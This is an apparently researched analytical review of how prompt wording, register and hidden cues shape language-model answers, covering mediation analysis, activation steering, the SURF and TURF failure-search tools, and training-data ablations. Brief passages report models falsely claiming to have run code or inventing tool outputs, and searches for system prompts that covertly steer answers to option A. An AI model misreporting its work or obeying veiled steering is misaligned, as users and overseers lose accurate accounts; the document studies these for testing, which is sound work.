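In 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model matched the previous turn's length significantly more closely than the human reply did. In 79.2% of the combinations, it reused more of the other speaker's words than the human did. Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones, although they repeated proper nouns more than people did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this convergence comes from pretraining on complete documents, many by a single author, which would reward a model for keeping the style consistent.

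These results show only an association, because the researchers didn't change the previous turn. The situation influences the length of both turns, since people write less when exchanging greetings than when explaining something. The human reply shows what a person would write in the same context, but not whether the model would have written more after a longer turn. A tester could find out by lengthening the previous turn without changing its meaning and running the model again.

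A model can also score well without adapting. Suppose turns have 10, 30 or 90 words, equally often. A random human reply then scores 0.60 on average, but a model that always writes 30 words scores 0.67. Blevins and colleagues noticed a similar problem with quantifiers such as "some". The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer of them than people did, by a similar amount whether or not the previous turn contained one. Some of its apparent convergence therefore came from using fewer quantifiers overall. Shuffling the model's own replies among the conversations would give a fairer baseline.

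The researchers also cut off every reply at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. The average turn in the English learners' dialogues had 13 words. A 150-word reply to such a turn would score 0.16, but cutting it to 30 words would raise the score to 0.60. The study is therefore a poor guide to reply length in ordinary chatbot use, where answers can run to hundreds of words.

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) compared reply lengths across user styles. Prompts in an engagement-seeking style got the longest replies and "hyperefficient" prompts got the shortest. Copying the prompt's style could produce this pattern, but so could a reasonable inference that a terse user wants a terse answer.

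### The same request in two registers

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, did change the prompts. They took 427 real writing requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two registers. The hedged version added words such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", collective words such as "we", and expressive adjectives, all of which earlier research associates with women's language. The direct version removed or replaced them.

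With some exceptions, GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model tended to answer direct prompts with longer words and harder sentences. GPT-4's answers to direct prompts were also more formal. On a scale that compares noun-like with verb-like words, its emails scored 63.1 after direct prompts and 60.2 after hedged ones, and its job applications scored 67.7 and 66.0 respectively.

The effects are modest. Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment with an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. The names made no significant difference. In the repetition's job applications, words averaged 5.4 letters after direct prompts and 5.3 after hedged ones, and the estimated reading level was US grade 13.7 compared with 13.3. The effect on length is the least certain, because word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails in the original experiment, and not in any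 type of document in the repetition.

Three people checked whether the rewrites kept the task, and by majority vote 57 of 60 did, though the standard was loose because "somewhat similar" counted as a pass. In a separate check of realism, the hedged rewrites scored 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones and 4.37 for real prompts. Some of the effect may therefore be a reaction to odd wording. A paraphrase that was equally long and awkward but had no hedges would have tested this.

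The published examples raise a more serious doubt, because several of them change the request:

- One direct prompt begins "Compose an email", and the hedged version begins "Let's compose an email together". The first answer is simply the email. The second opens with an offer to help and some remarks about structure before it reaches the draft, which is a sensible reply to somebody who proposes to write together.
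- A student's request for help with an email to a professor became a request for guidance on "how to write" one.
- The hedged version of a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter asks the model to make it "more engaging" and to bring out the instructor's passion. Neither wish appears in the direct version.

If the scores cover the whole answer, a chatty introduction lowers the formality score even when the email is identical. Scoring only the draft would fix that, but it wouldn't help with the sailing instructor, whose letter should change. The experiment is good evidence that the rewrites changed GPT-4's answers, but much weaker evidence that hedging alone changed them.

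### Can copying explain the difference?

Copying plays some part. Hedged email prompts contained an average of 9.0 hedges, and direct ones contained 3.3. The emails GPT-4 wrote in reply averaged 1.5 and 1.0 hedges respectively, so the gap between the emails was about a tenth of the gap between the prompts.

But the model didn't copy everything. Markers of politeness were 7 to 60 times as dense in the hedged prompts, yet the answers to both kinds of prompt were about equally polite. GPT-4's emails were shorter after hedged prompts, even though the hedged prompt is the longer one in every published example. These comparisons between paired prompts are the best evidence against a general habit of copying.

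Van Koevering and Field rely more on regressions. For each type of document, they predicted a feature of the answer from the same feature of the prompt and reported R², the share of the variation among answers that the prediction explains. The highest R² was 0.34 for complexity and 0.08 for style. (The text gives 3.7% for the formality of emails, but the table gives 8.1%, which agrees with the reported slope.) They conclude that mirroring can't account for the differences between the two registers.

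That conclusion doesn't follow, because a low R² is compatible with copying that explains the entire average difference. Direct prompts were about 15 points more formal than hedged ones, and the emails written in reply were about 3 points more formal. Suppose GPT-4 copies a fifth of any difference in formality, and nothing else about the register matters. Copying then accounts for all 3 points. If the answers also have a standard deviation of 8 points for unrelated reasons, such as the subject of the email, and the prompts differ only by register, then

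R² ≈ (3/2)² / (8² + (3/2)²) ≈ 3%.

Register would also explain only 3% of the variation here, so the same standard would rule it out as an explanation for the difference too.

The regressions also compare different requests, which brings back the confounding that the pairs removed. Someone who wants an apology written will probably use polite words in the request, and the apology will be polite whether or not the model copies the prompt's style. This may be why politer prompts got slightly politer answers in the regressions, even though the hedged and direct versions showed no average difference.

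A better analysis would keep each pair together and fit

A_direct − A_hedged = α + b × (P_direct − P_hedged) + error,

where A is the formality of the answer and P is the formality of the prompt. Copying of formality predicts that α, the difference that remains when the prompts are equally formal, is zero. If nearly every pair differs by about 15 points, though, the data contain little information about α. The tester would need a third version of each request that is as informal as the hedged one but has no hedges, tag questions or "we". If that version lowered the formality of the answers just as much, copying would be a sufficient explanation.

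### Copied words as a mediator

Copying could also affect a different feature indirectly. The model might copy the hedges, and the hedges might then make the answer easier to read. *Mediation analysis* divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*, and the part that doesn't. In the simplest version,

total effect = c′ + a × b.

Here a is the effect of the prompt's register on the number of hedges in the answer, b is the effect of each hedge on readability, and c′ is the register's effect on readability that doesn't pass through hedges. Hedged prompts added about half a hedge to an email. In the repetition with names, they also raised its readability by 1.7 points on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 100. If each hedge added 1 point, copied hedges would account for about 0.5 of the 1.7 points.

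Van Koevering and Field tested hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives in the answers as mediators. They found partial mediation for only a few outcomes and inferred that the model changes its overall register instead of echoing individual words.

This needs assumptions that the experiment doesn't guarantee. The researchers controlled the register of the prompt but not the number of hedges in the answer, so anything that affects both hedges and readability distorts b. An opening offer to help, for example, could easily affect both. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) calls the assumptions behind such analyses "extremely strong", and stronger than those needed for ordinary causal claims from observational data.

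Even the direction of b is uncertain here. The mediators appear to be raw counts, and a longer answer has room for more hedges. That may be why the four features together explain 34% of the variation in email length.

A program computes readability from the text, so a more direct test is to delete the hedges from the answers and compute the scores again. If the gap remains, the hedges themselves didn't produce it, although they could still have influenced the words the model wrote after them.

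### Changing activations instead of words

With an open model, researchers can also intervene inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes *activations*, which are lists of numbers for each token at each layer. Three methods use them:

- *Probing* trains a small classifier to predict something, such as the register of the prompt, from the activations.
- *Activation patching* copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.
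- *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies probing results as associations. A probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it. Patching and steering are interventions.

Activation patching keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model's activations at one place, so it can test whether an effect passes through that place. Rewording the prompt is less specific because it changes everything the model computes from the new words. Patching is a form of mediation analysis in which the researcher can set the mediator.

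*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching attributes to one component includes that component's interactions with others. In a GPT-2 circuit, patching missed some components whose role depended on the rest of the network and overstated the importance of others.

Van Koevering and Field used all three methods on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. A probe on the first layer could tell hedged prompts from direct ones with 96.2% accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the fifth layer and stayed above 96% through the last layer.

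A program that searched for "maybe" and "isn't it?" would probably do nearly as well, so the early layers may encode little more than the presence of those words. The probe did no better than chance on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. This is also odd, because the average embedding of a prompt full of hedges should differ from that of a prompt without them.

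In the patching experiment, they copied activations layer by layer from the run on the direct prompt into the run on the hedged prompt. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average change was between 6.4 and 6.6 in the most affected early layers and 5.4 in layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of register.

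The figures are weak evidence for that location. Every later layer works from the output of the earlier ones, so an early patch will have a large effect after almost any change of wording. Copying all the activations of any layer from the direct prompt would make the rest of the network continue as it does for that prompt. The divergence also measures only the size of the change in output, so a patch that merely disrupts the model scores as highly as one that makes the answer more formal.

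A directed measure would be more informative. Let q be the probability that an answer begins with the draft and not with an offer to help. The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

(q_patched − q_hedged) / (q_direct − q_hedged),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the effect of the direct prompt. The same calculation with a patch from a matched paraphrase would show how much of the effect is specific to register.

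Steering worked only within a narrow range. A moderate push towards the hedged register made Llama write uncertain text such as "I'm not sure if". An equal push in the opposite direction produced formatting errors, and doubling either push produced only repeated words. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the representation of register is entangled with features necessary for coherent writing. The successful case looks like copying, since pushing the activations towards those of hedged prompts made the answers hedge. A vector that simplified the vocabulary without adding hedges would be evidence for a learned link.

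### Internal directions for format

Other researchers have steered format more successfully. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, started from pairs of requests with and without a format instruction. One pair asks for facts about Lionel Messi, with and without a demand for valid JSON. They computed the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt,

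v = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i⁺ − x_i),

where x_i⁺ comes from the request with the instruction and x_i from the request without it. They then added a scaled version of v at one layer while the model answered new requests. Without any written instruction, the share of answers in the intended format rose from about 10% to about 30% across four small models. Written instructions alone achieved 60% to 90%, so the vector captures only part of what the words do.

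Pushing a model harder toward a style can produce that style more reliably but lower the quality of its answers. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) found directions for eight styles, including concise and verbose, and wrote them into the model's weights. Llama 3 8B then showed the intended style in 95% of its answers on average, but GPT-4's rating of their quality fell from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10. Asking for the style in the system prompt worked better than editing the weights, producing the style in 99% of answers with a quality rating of 7.62.

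It is less clear which layers of a model determine the length and structure of an answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the answer and the number of steps in a mathematical solution, most accurately in the middle layers. In contrast, *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found units related to length in the second layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat. Probes can also succeed by recognising the task, since some questions need longer answers than others. Comparing two wordings of the same question would remove that shortcut.

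Testers could use these directions to study an accidental cue, although none of the directions comes from one. Suppose u is the direction for "answer in a list", found from explicit requests. The tester measures the activations x along this direction, z = x · u, with and without the label "Task:". If the label raises z, the tester subtracts the increase from the activations along u and lets the model answer. If the extra lists then disappear, the label probably works through the same representation as an explicit request for a list. If they remain, it works in some other way.

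Such a test needs control directions, just as a prompt test needs a matched paraphrase. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a target task with other vectors of the same size. In a Llama model, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the others at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector's effect was 0.54, but three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. Without those comparisons, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the target vector's direction.

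### Step-by-step format without reasoning

Worked steps are a format, but writing them also helps a model reach the right answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two roles in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features whose activity differed between prompts asking for a direct answer and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning.

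In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying one such feature only while the model produced its first token raised the direct prompt's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the step-by-step prompt's 79.3%. The average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83, far short of the 234 with the step-by-step prompt.

To check that the feature didn't simply represent the format, He and colleagues wrote a pseudo-reasoning prompt that told the model to restate the problem step by step, with words such as "First" and "Next", but to do no calculations before answering. The feature was less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt, but highly active with prompts such as "Solve carefully", which don't mention steps. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't track step-by-step wording, although it might have been responding to the ban on calculation. A prompt that asked for the same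 restatement without the ban would help rule that out.

They also suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the average answer grew from 421 tokens to 479. The model still wrote long answers, but most were wrong, so a test that measured only length would have missed the drop in accuracy. Suppressing 25 random features equally strongly would show how much of this effect was general damage to the model.

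Gemma 3 4B scored 74.0% on the mathematics problems when He and colleagues steered a single feature, but only 16.2% when they steered with the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, as Stolfo and colleagues did in their format experiments. He and colleagues argue that the average difference mixes reasoning with formatting and length. The vector for hedged language may have the same problem, since it is also an average difference between two sets of prompts.

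A similar analysis could help explain why extraction-style headings made Tülu 3 answer logic questions more briefly and less accurately. If the headings also reduced the activity of a reasoning feature, and restoring that activity recovered the accuracy while the answers stayed short, then the headings had affected the reasoning as well as the format. If accuracy recovered only when the model wrote out its steps again, the short format would be the more likely cause of the errors.

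## How are unsuspected links found and traced to training data?

A paired test needs a suspected cue, and few people would guess that "elucidate" makes a model write code. A fixed set of test prompts is unlikely to reveal such a link, because a few hundred prompts will usually miss a failure that occurs in one request in ten thousand. Programs that adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves tend to find strings that real users would hardly ever type, as Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*.

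Rahn and colleagues instead search over categories of request that are described in ordinary language and are general enough to come up in real use. Murray and colleagues adapted the idea to look for behaviours that are normal in one context but appear in another where they don't belong. Their tool SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) finds prompts that produce a given failure, and TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) searches for the training examples behind it.

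### How SURF searches

SURF needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models. It starts from a long list of *attributes*, short descriptions of a request such as "The query is in Russian". A language model wrote the list by describing the requests in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. The tester adds a *rubric* defining what counts as a failure. One published rubric covers contradicting a user who is right. Under this rubric, denying that John F. Kennedy was assassinated is a severe violation, while answering "Is the Earth round?" with "No, it is not round, it is an oblate spheroid" is a moderate one.

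Each run then repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all the drawn attributes.
3. The model under test answers it.
4. A judge, which is another language model, scores the answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 is meant to indicate an unambiguous failure.
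5. The program stores the highest-scoring prompts from this and earlier rounds, and uses them to decide which attributes to draw more often.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that carry it:

w(a) = Σ_j s_j × 1[a ∈ A_j],

where s_j is the score of stored prompt j, A_j is its set of attributes, and the bracket equals 1 if a is in the set and 0 otherwise. Dividing each weight by the total gives the chance of drawing that attribute.

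Suppose a search for needless code has stored three prompts:

| Stored prompt | Score | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | conditional sentences, formal vocabulary |
| 2 | 60 | conditional sentences, everyday advice |
| 3 | 30 | formal vocabulary, written in Russian |

Conditional sentences have a weight of 90 + 60 = 150, formal vocabulary 90 + 30 = 120, everyday advice 60 and Russian 30. The total is 360, so their chances on the next draw are 42%, 33%, 17% and 8%. Suppose the next round produces a prompt with conditional sentences and everyday advice that scores 80. If the store holds only three prompts, the new one replaces prompt 3. The weights become 230, 90, 140 and 0, and the chances become 50%, 20%, 30% and 0%.

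Everyday advice is now almost twice as likely to be drawn, although it may have no effect and simply appear alongside conditional sentences. The weights therefore guide the search but are poor evidence of which attribute is the cue. Russian can no longer be drawn, because the formula excludes any attribute that no stored prompt carries. A run can therefore only recombine attributes from its first round, which are at most 1,800 from a list based on about 940,000 requests. Murray and colleagues partly compensate by running 15 searches in parallel, since each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt. They stop when the scores level off, usually after 5 to 15 rounds.

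### Needless code in deployed models

In February 2026, Murray and colleagues reported results for seven models, most of which their developers have since replaced. For each model and type of failure, they took 75 outputs from the searches and counted those that violated the rubric. The figures for needless code were:

| Model | Outputs with needless code |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% |
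| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% |

The 0% result for GPT-5.1 is puzzling, because the same paper shows the model turning a few lines of weather advice into a Python program. It also describes the model going "over the top" when a user wanted to know the time. Murray and colleagues don't reconcile these examples with the 0%. The examples may have come from other runs, or the judge may have scored them too low to count. The paper concedes that such programs are "not necessarily bad solutions", so a lenient score would be understandable. GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote unrequested code, and the 0% shows only that one set of searches ended without a clear case.

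A failed search can be more informative when there is separate evidence about the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, much as Tülu 3 invents sympy outputs. It found no prompts that made the model lash out at the user, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000.

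The paper then fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of each behaviour, allowing training to change only a fraction of the adjustable parameters. The model learned to falsely claim it had run code by changing far fewer parameters than the other two behaviours required. This suggests that the other two were further from what the model already did, and that the search hadn't just missed them. The comparison covers only three behaviours, however, and nobody has reported a similar check for GPT-5.1 and needless code.

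SURF's positive results also need checking, because the search selects prompts that scored highly and some will have done so by chance. If a prompt produces needless code 10% of the time, the search may store it because it happened to sample one of those answers. Murray and colleagues therefore took the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version, or 90,000 answers per experiment. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except for needless mathematics, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

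This is good evidence that most of the failures weren't due to chance in sampling or to one exact wording. It doesn't identify the cue, because the rewordings kept the substance of each prompt and presumably most of its attributes. To find the cue, a tester would have to remove one attribute at a time.

### Why these are not rates in ordinary use

The 28% figure for Haiku 4.5 is based on the 75 highest-scoring outputs SURF found, so it doesn't measure how often Haiku writes needless code in ordinary conversations. SURF tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, with 360 prompts a round, 5 to 15 rounds and 15 parallel runs. Even if only one ordinary request in 10,000 caused needless code, a good search could return 75 prompts that all did.

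The figures are also a poor way to rank models. SURF searches separately for each model, so Opus's 32% and Gemini's 12% come from different prompts. A model with one narrow but easily found weakness could score 100%, and one with many faint weaknesses only 10%. The searches ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts before a conversation. Adding Anthropic's own system prompt to the Claude models lowered their rates.

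Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a search for failures shifts the mix of prompts towards those that cause them, so it shows where a model fails but not how often. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* runs a model on prompts that resemble real use, so it can estimate how common a behaviour is, but the estimate becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

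Eshra and colleagues keep track of the probability during the search. They draw random prompts, keep the most extreme fraction p₀, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If m − 1 such cuts are complete and n of the final N prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is

p = p₀^(m−1) × n / N.

Suppose each cut keeps a tenth of the prompts. If 30 of 100 prompts produce the behaviour after two cuts, its probability is 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.3%. One of the behaviours they measured was extreme answer length, an aspect of format. Their prompts are strings of tokens that a program generates from random numbers, so their estimates don't describe ordinary use either. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same artificial mix of prompts. For a format cue, the simplest approach is to run a paired test of SURF's candidate on a sample of real requests.

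### A failure with no clear cue

SURF also led Murray and colleagues to Haiku 4.5's habit of rejecting correct sums. The case shows how hard it can be to get from a reliable failure to a cue. Haiku rejected most small sums, with exceptions where the two numbers were equal or one was double the other. The researchers then wrote about 60 versions of "Is 2+5=7?", ran each 20 times and counted how often Haiku answered "no". This is a selection:

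| "No" every time | "No" in between | Never "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | Is two+5=7? (65%) | Is two+five=seven? |
| Is 2 + 5 = 7? | Is 2.+5=7? (60%) | Is (2+5)=7? |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | Will 2+5=7? (20%) | Is it true that 2+5=7? |
| Does 2+5=7? | Is 2+5.0=7? (5%) | Could 2+5=7? |
| Is 2+5=7 correct? | | 2+5=7, correct? |

The failure rate stayed at or near 100% when the prompt had extra spaces, a missing question mark, an exclamation mark or a request for a yes or no answer. Other changes that look just as minor, such as putting brackets around "2+5", removed the failure. Chance can't explain these contrasts. With 20 runs, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, and 20 failures with a rate as low as 83%.

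Every simple explanation fails on some pair. Replacing "true" with "correct" in "Is it true that 2+5=7?" raises the rate of "no" answers from 0% to 100%, so a tester with only that pair might conclude that "correct" is the cue. But "2+5=7, correct?" never gets a "no". "Is 2.0+5=7?" always gets a "no", with or without the decimal, but "Is 2+5.0=7?" rarely does. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern of syntax or formatting. The cue may be a combination of features, or something in how the model represents the sentence that can't be described simply in words.

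These results also show that averaging over rewordings can hide how much the wording matters. Of the listed versions, 33 always got a "no" and 16 never did, so the wording nearly determined the answer. (For "Is 2+5≠7?", one of the 33, "no" is the right answer.) The average rate of "no" across all the listed versions is about 65%, which could equally describe a failure that occurs two times in three whatever the wording. SURF's robustness check also reports averages, so some of its moderately frequent failures may likewise always occur with some wordings and never with others. Reporting the spread across rewordings as well would show whether they do.

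### Tracing an answer to training data

Given a prompt and a bad answer, TURF looks for training examples that might explain the answer. A plain text search is sometimes enough. For example, Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and searching its training data for that name turns up several refusals. But most cues, such as a formal tone, don't correspond to one distinctive word.

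The tool therefore needs a description of the whole training set. For each example, a language model lists ten attributes of the request and ten of the answer. A program converts each attribute into an embedding, then sorts the request attributes into 25,000 clusters so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. Murray and colleagues first tried embedding whole requests, but the results mixed up meaning and syntax. Embedding a written description of a request's style avoids some of this problem.

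Given a bad answer, TURF goes through four steps:

1. One judge describes the answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks the attributes most responsible for the violation.
2. For each of these, the program retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of request attributes appears in the examples it retrieved.
4. It matches the attributes of the failing prompt to the clusters, and names the one with the highest count as the trigger.

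When Tülu 3 wrote code in response to an elaborately worded request, the answer's attribute was "The response provides extensive code examples". Of the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 831 were responses to requests in the cluster defined by highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. TURF therefore identified that vocabulary as the trigger.

That count estimates P(formal | code), how common formal wording is among requests that received code. A model that learns to predict answers needs the reverse, P(code | formal), which also depends on how common formal wording is elsewhere. Suppose 10% of all the answers contain extensive code, and 83% of the requests for those answers are formal. If 5% of the other requests are formal, then

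P(code | formal) = (0.83 × 0.1) / (0.83 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 65%.

If 40% of the other requests are formal, the figure is only 19%. Both cases would give a count of about 831. Murray and colleagues don't report the share of formal requests in the rest of the data, but the concentration of "elucidate" in one coding collection suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

A much lower count can be stronger evidence if the feature is rare in the training data. Tülu 3 sometimes says that other companies' models come from Ai2. TURF linked this error to questions about who created an AI model, with a count of 212. Only 220 of the 940,000 training requests concern the model's identity, so such requests were about 900 times as common among the retrieved examples as in the data overall. Dividing each count by the feature's overall frequency would make the counts comparable.

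A high count also doesn't show that a link is spurious. In another example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, "in 10 words or less, no code", and the model gives a long answer with code. The feature with the highest count, 847, is the mention of a programming concept in the request, which is often a good reason to write code. The model's error was ignoring an explicit instruction, and the count doesn't show why it did so.

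### From a count to a cause

TURF's result is correlational even when the count is high and the feature is rare elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also starts with a correlational step, in which it searches the training data for attributes that correlate with a label. A classifier may rely on only some of these attributes, so the method then tests the classifier causally.

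The causal test for a language model is a paired test with matched paraphrases. It could show that formal vocabulary makes Tülu 3 write code, but not whether the coding collection created the link, because formal wording might also accompany code in the pretraining data.

A data ablation can answer that question, as it did for Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct". Deleting the coding collection would probably reduce code in responses to every kind of request, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. A more precise ablation would reword the collection's requests in plain language, keep the answers and retrain. If the new model answered formal and plain requests with code equally often, the original wording of those training requests would have been the cause.

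Retraining a model to test every possible cue would take too much compute, but TURF makes such tests practical by narrowing 940,000 examples to one feature and a few collections. TURF requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude, GPT or Gemini. Murray and colleagues traced behaviours only to supervised fine-tuning data, so they could have missed links that began in preference training or reinforcement learning.

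### Steering a model with unrelated text

SURF looks for cues in requests that a user might plausibly send. In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues instead searched for system prompts that change a model's answers even though their subject is unrelated to the task. A typical prompt might describe a sealed chamber or a night watch, then tell the model to answer the question directly.

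Their search starts with 24 prompts written by a language model. A filter rejects any that contain forbidden words, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The program tests the rest on some of the training questions, keeps the best five and asks the language model for 24 variations. After three rounds of variation, it selects the prompt that performs best on separate validation questions. The program scores prompts by the share of correct answers, so it doesn't need a judge.

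The table shows average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks. The general prompts are seven standard ones, such as a request to reason step by step. PromptWizard is a program that improves prompts for a particular task.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
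| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The comparison with the general prompts favours the unrelated prompts, because the search picked the best of many candidates for each benchmark. The comparison with PromptWizard is fairer, and the largest model still gained five points there.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model choose option A. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. On OpenBookQA, an easier science test, Llama chose A 82% of the time, compared with 35% under the direct instruction.

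These prompts were probably related to the task. The researchers told the language model that wrote them to hint at the first option, and suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". A model that then chooses A may have reasonably inferred a veiled instruction from the wording. Another experiment also suggests that steering towards A depended on what the prompt meant. When the prompts consisted mostly of gibberish, with a little English to specify the form of the answer, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA was just as high as with readable prompts (55% and 54%), but it chose option A only 57% of the time.

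Results for numerical answers are weaker still. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, prompts intended to produce even numbers did so in 69% to 75% of answers. Batorski and colleagues don't report the rate without steering, and many of the correct answers may be even anyway. Prompts intended to produce prime numbers did so about 15% of the time in all four models.

They conclude that the prompts transfer poorly between models and between benchmarks. Their evidence is stronger for benchmarks. OLMo scored 90% on GSM8K with the prompt found for it, 85% with the prompt from another mathematics benchmark, and 14% with the prompt from MedQA, the medical exam. Some of the drop to 14% may be due to answer format, since a prompt for multiple-choice questions presumably tells the model to finish with a letter, and GSM8K answers should be numbers.

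When the researchers gave the two smallest models OLMo's prompts on the same benchmarks, five of six scores were only 1 to 5 points lower than with the models' own prompts, and the sixth was 15 points lower. The small models had gained little from unrelated prompts, so there was little gain to lose. A single prompt can also work across tasks. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3% with one prompt chosen for all seven benchmarks together, the same as with separate prompts.

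Testers of output format could use this search by scoring each prompt on the share of answers that contain a list or a code block. The search might find cues that nobody had thought to describe. But testers would learn little about everyday requests from a strange system prompt that produces lists, and they would still have to check the prompt for hints.

### Errors from the judge and the starting list

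A search that maximises a judge's score will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose SURF tries 30,000 prompts, of which 30 cause real failures. If the judge recognises all 30 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 330 prompts, and only 9% of those are real failures. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which people checked 312 failures flagged by automated classifiers and confirmed only 19.

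Sampling more answers doesn't correct the judge's errors, because a judge that misreads a type of answer will probably misread it in all 100 samples. SURF also instructs the judge to favor surprising answers and realistic requests, so a high score partly reflects how interesting a case is. Claude Opus 4.5 judged several models, including itself, and a model may rate its own habits as less objectionable than a user would.

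Testers can use a program to reliably detect formatting such as code blocks, so the judge only has to decide whether the request called for it. People should then check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers, since checking only the flagged ones would not reveal what the judge had missed.

SURF's starting list of attributes also limits the search. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training requests, which may be one reason Tülu 3 had the highest rate of needless code. Other developers' data presumably contains features the list lacks, so the figures for Claude, GPT and Gemini may miss links specific to those models. A developer could address this by building the list from its own data.

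Even a complete list would contain only features that a language model described. These descriptions probably wouldn't distinguish "2.0+5" from "2+5.0", although the difference nearly determines whether Haiku accepts the sum. The model that writes the prompts can also hide cues. If it always writes complete, tidy sentences, and such sentences help to trigger code, every prompt will contain that cue and the attribute weights can't reveal it. Using several models to write the prompts, or starting from real requests, would expose some of these cues.

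## What weakens an unwanted link?

If a link comes from a known group of training examples, developers can change those examples and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues tested this on a habit of Tülu 3 that affects the content of answers, not their layout. Its training data includes about 11,000 prompts meant to make it push back against users and reject false premises. About 250 of them attribute an invention to the wrong person, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the paired answers deny the attribution. The trained model also denies true attributions phrased the same way. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he didn't.

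### Changing the training data

Murray and colleagues retrained the model while varying the number of examples that deny false attributions and the number that answer normally when the same form of question contains a true attribution. Removing the denials and adding the normal answers each made the model reject fewer true attributions. Removing the whole pushback collection also lowered the background rate of rejection, so examples with other wordings had contributed to the error. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of false attributions, so they lost little of the intended behaviour.

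Removing the 250 denials means the data no longer ties the question form to a denial. Adding 250 normal answers instead makes the share of denials among such questions 250 / (250 + 250) = 50%, and a model can fit both kinds of example only by using whether the attribution is true. Adding examples therefore preserves the lesson the developers wanted.

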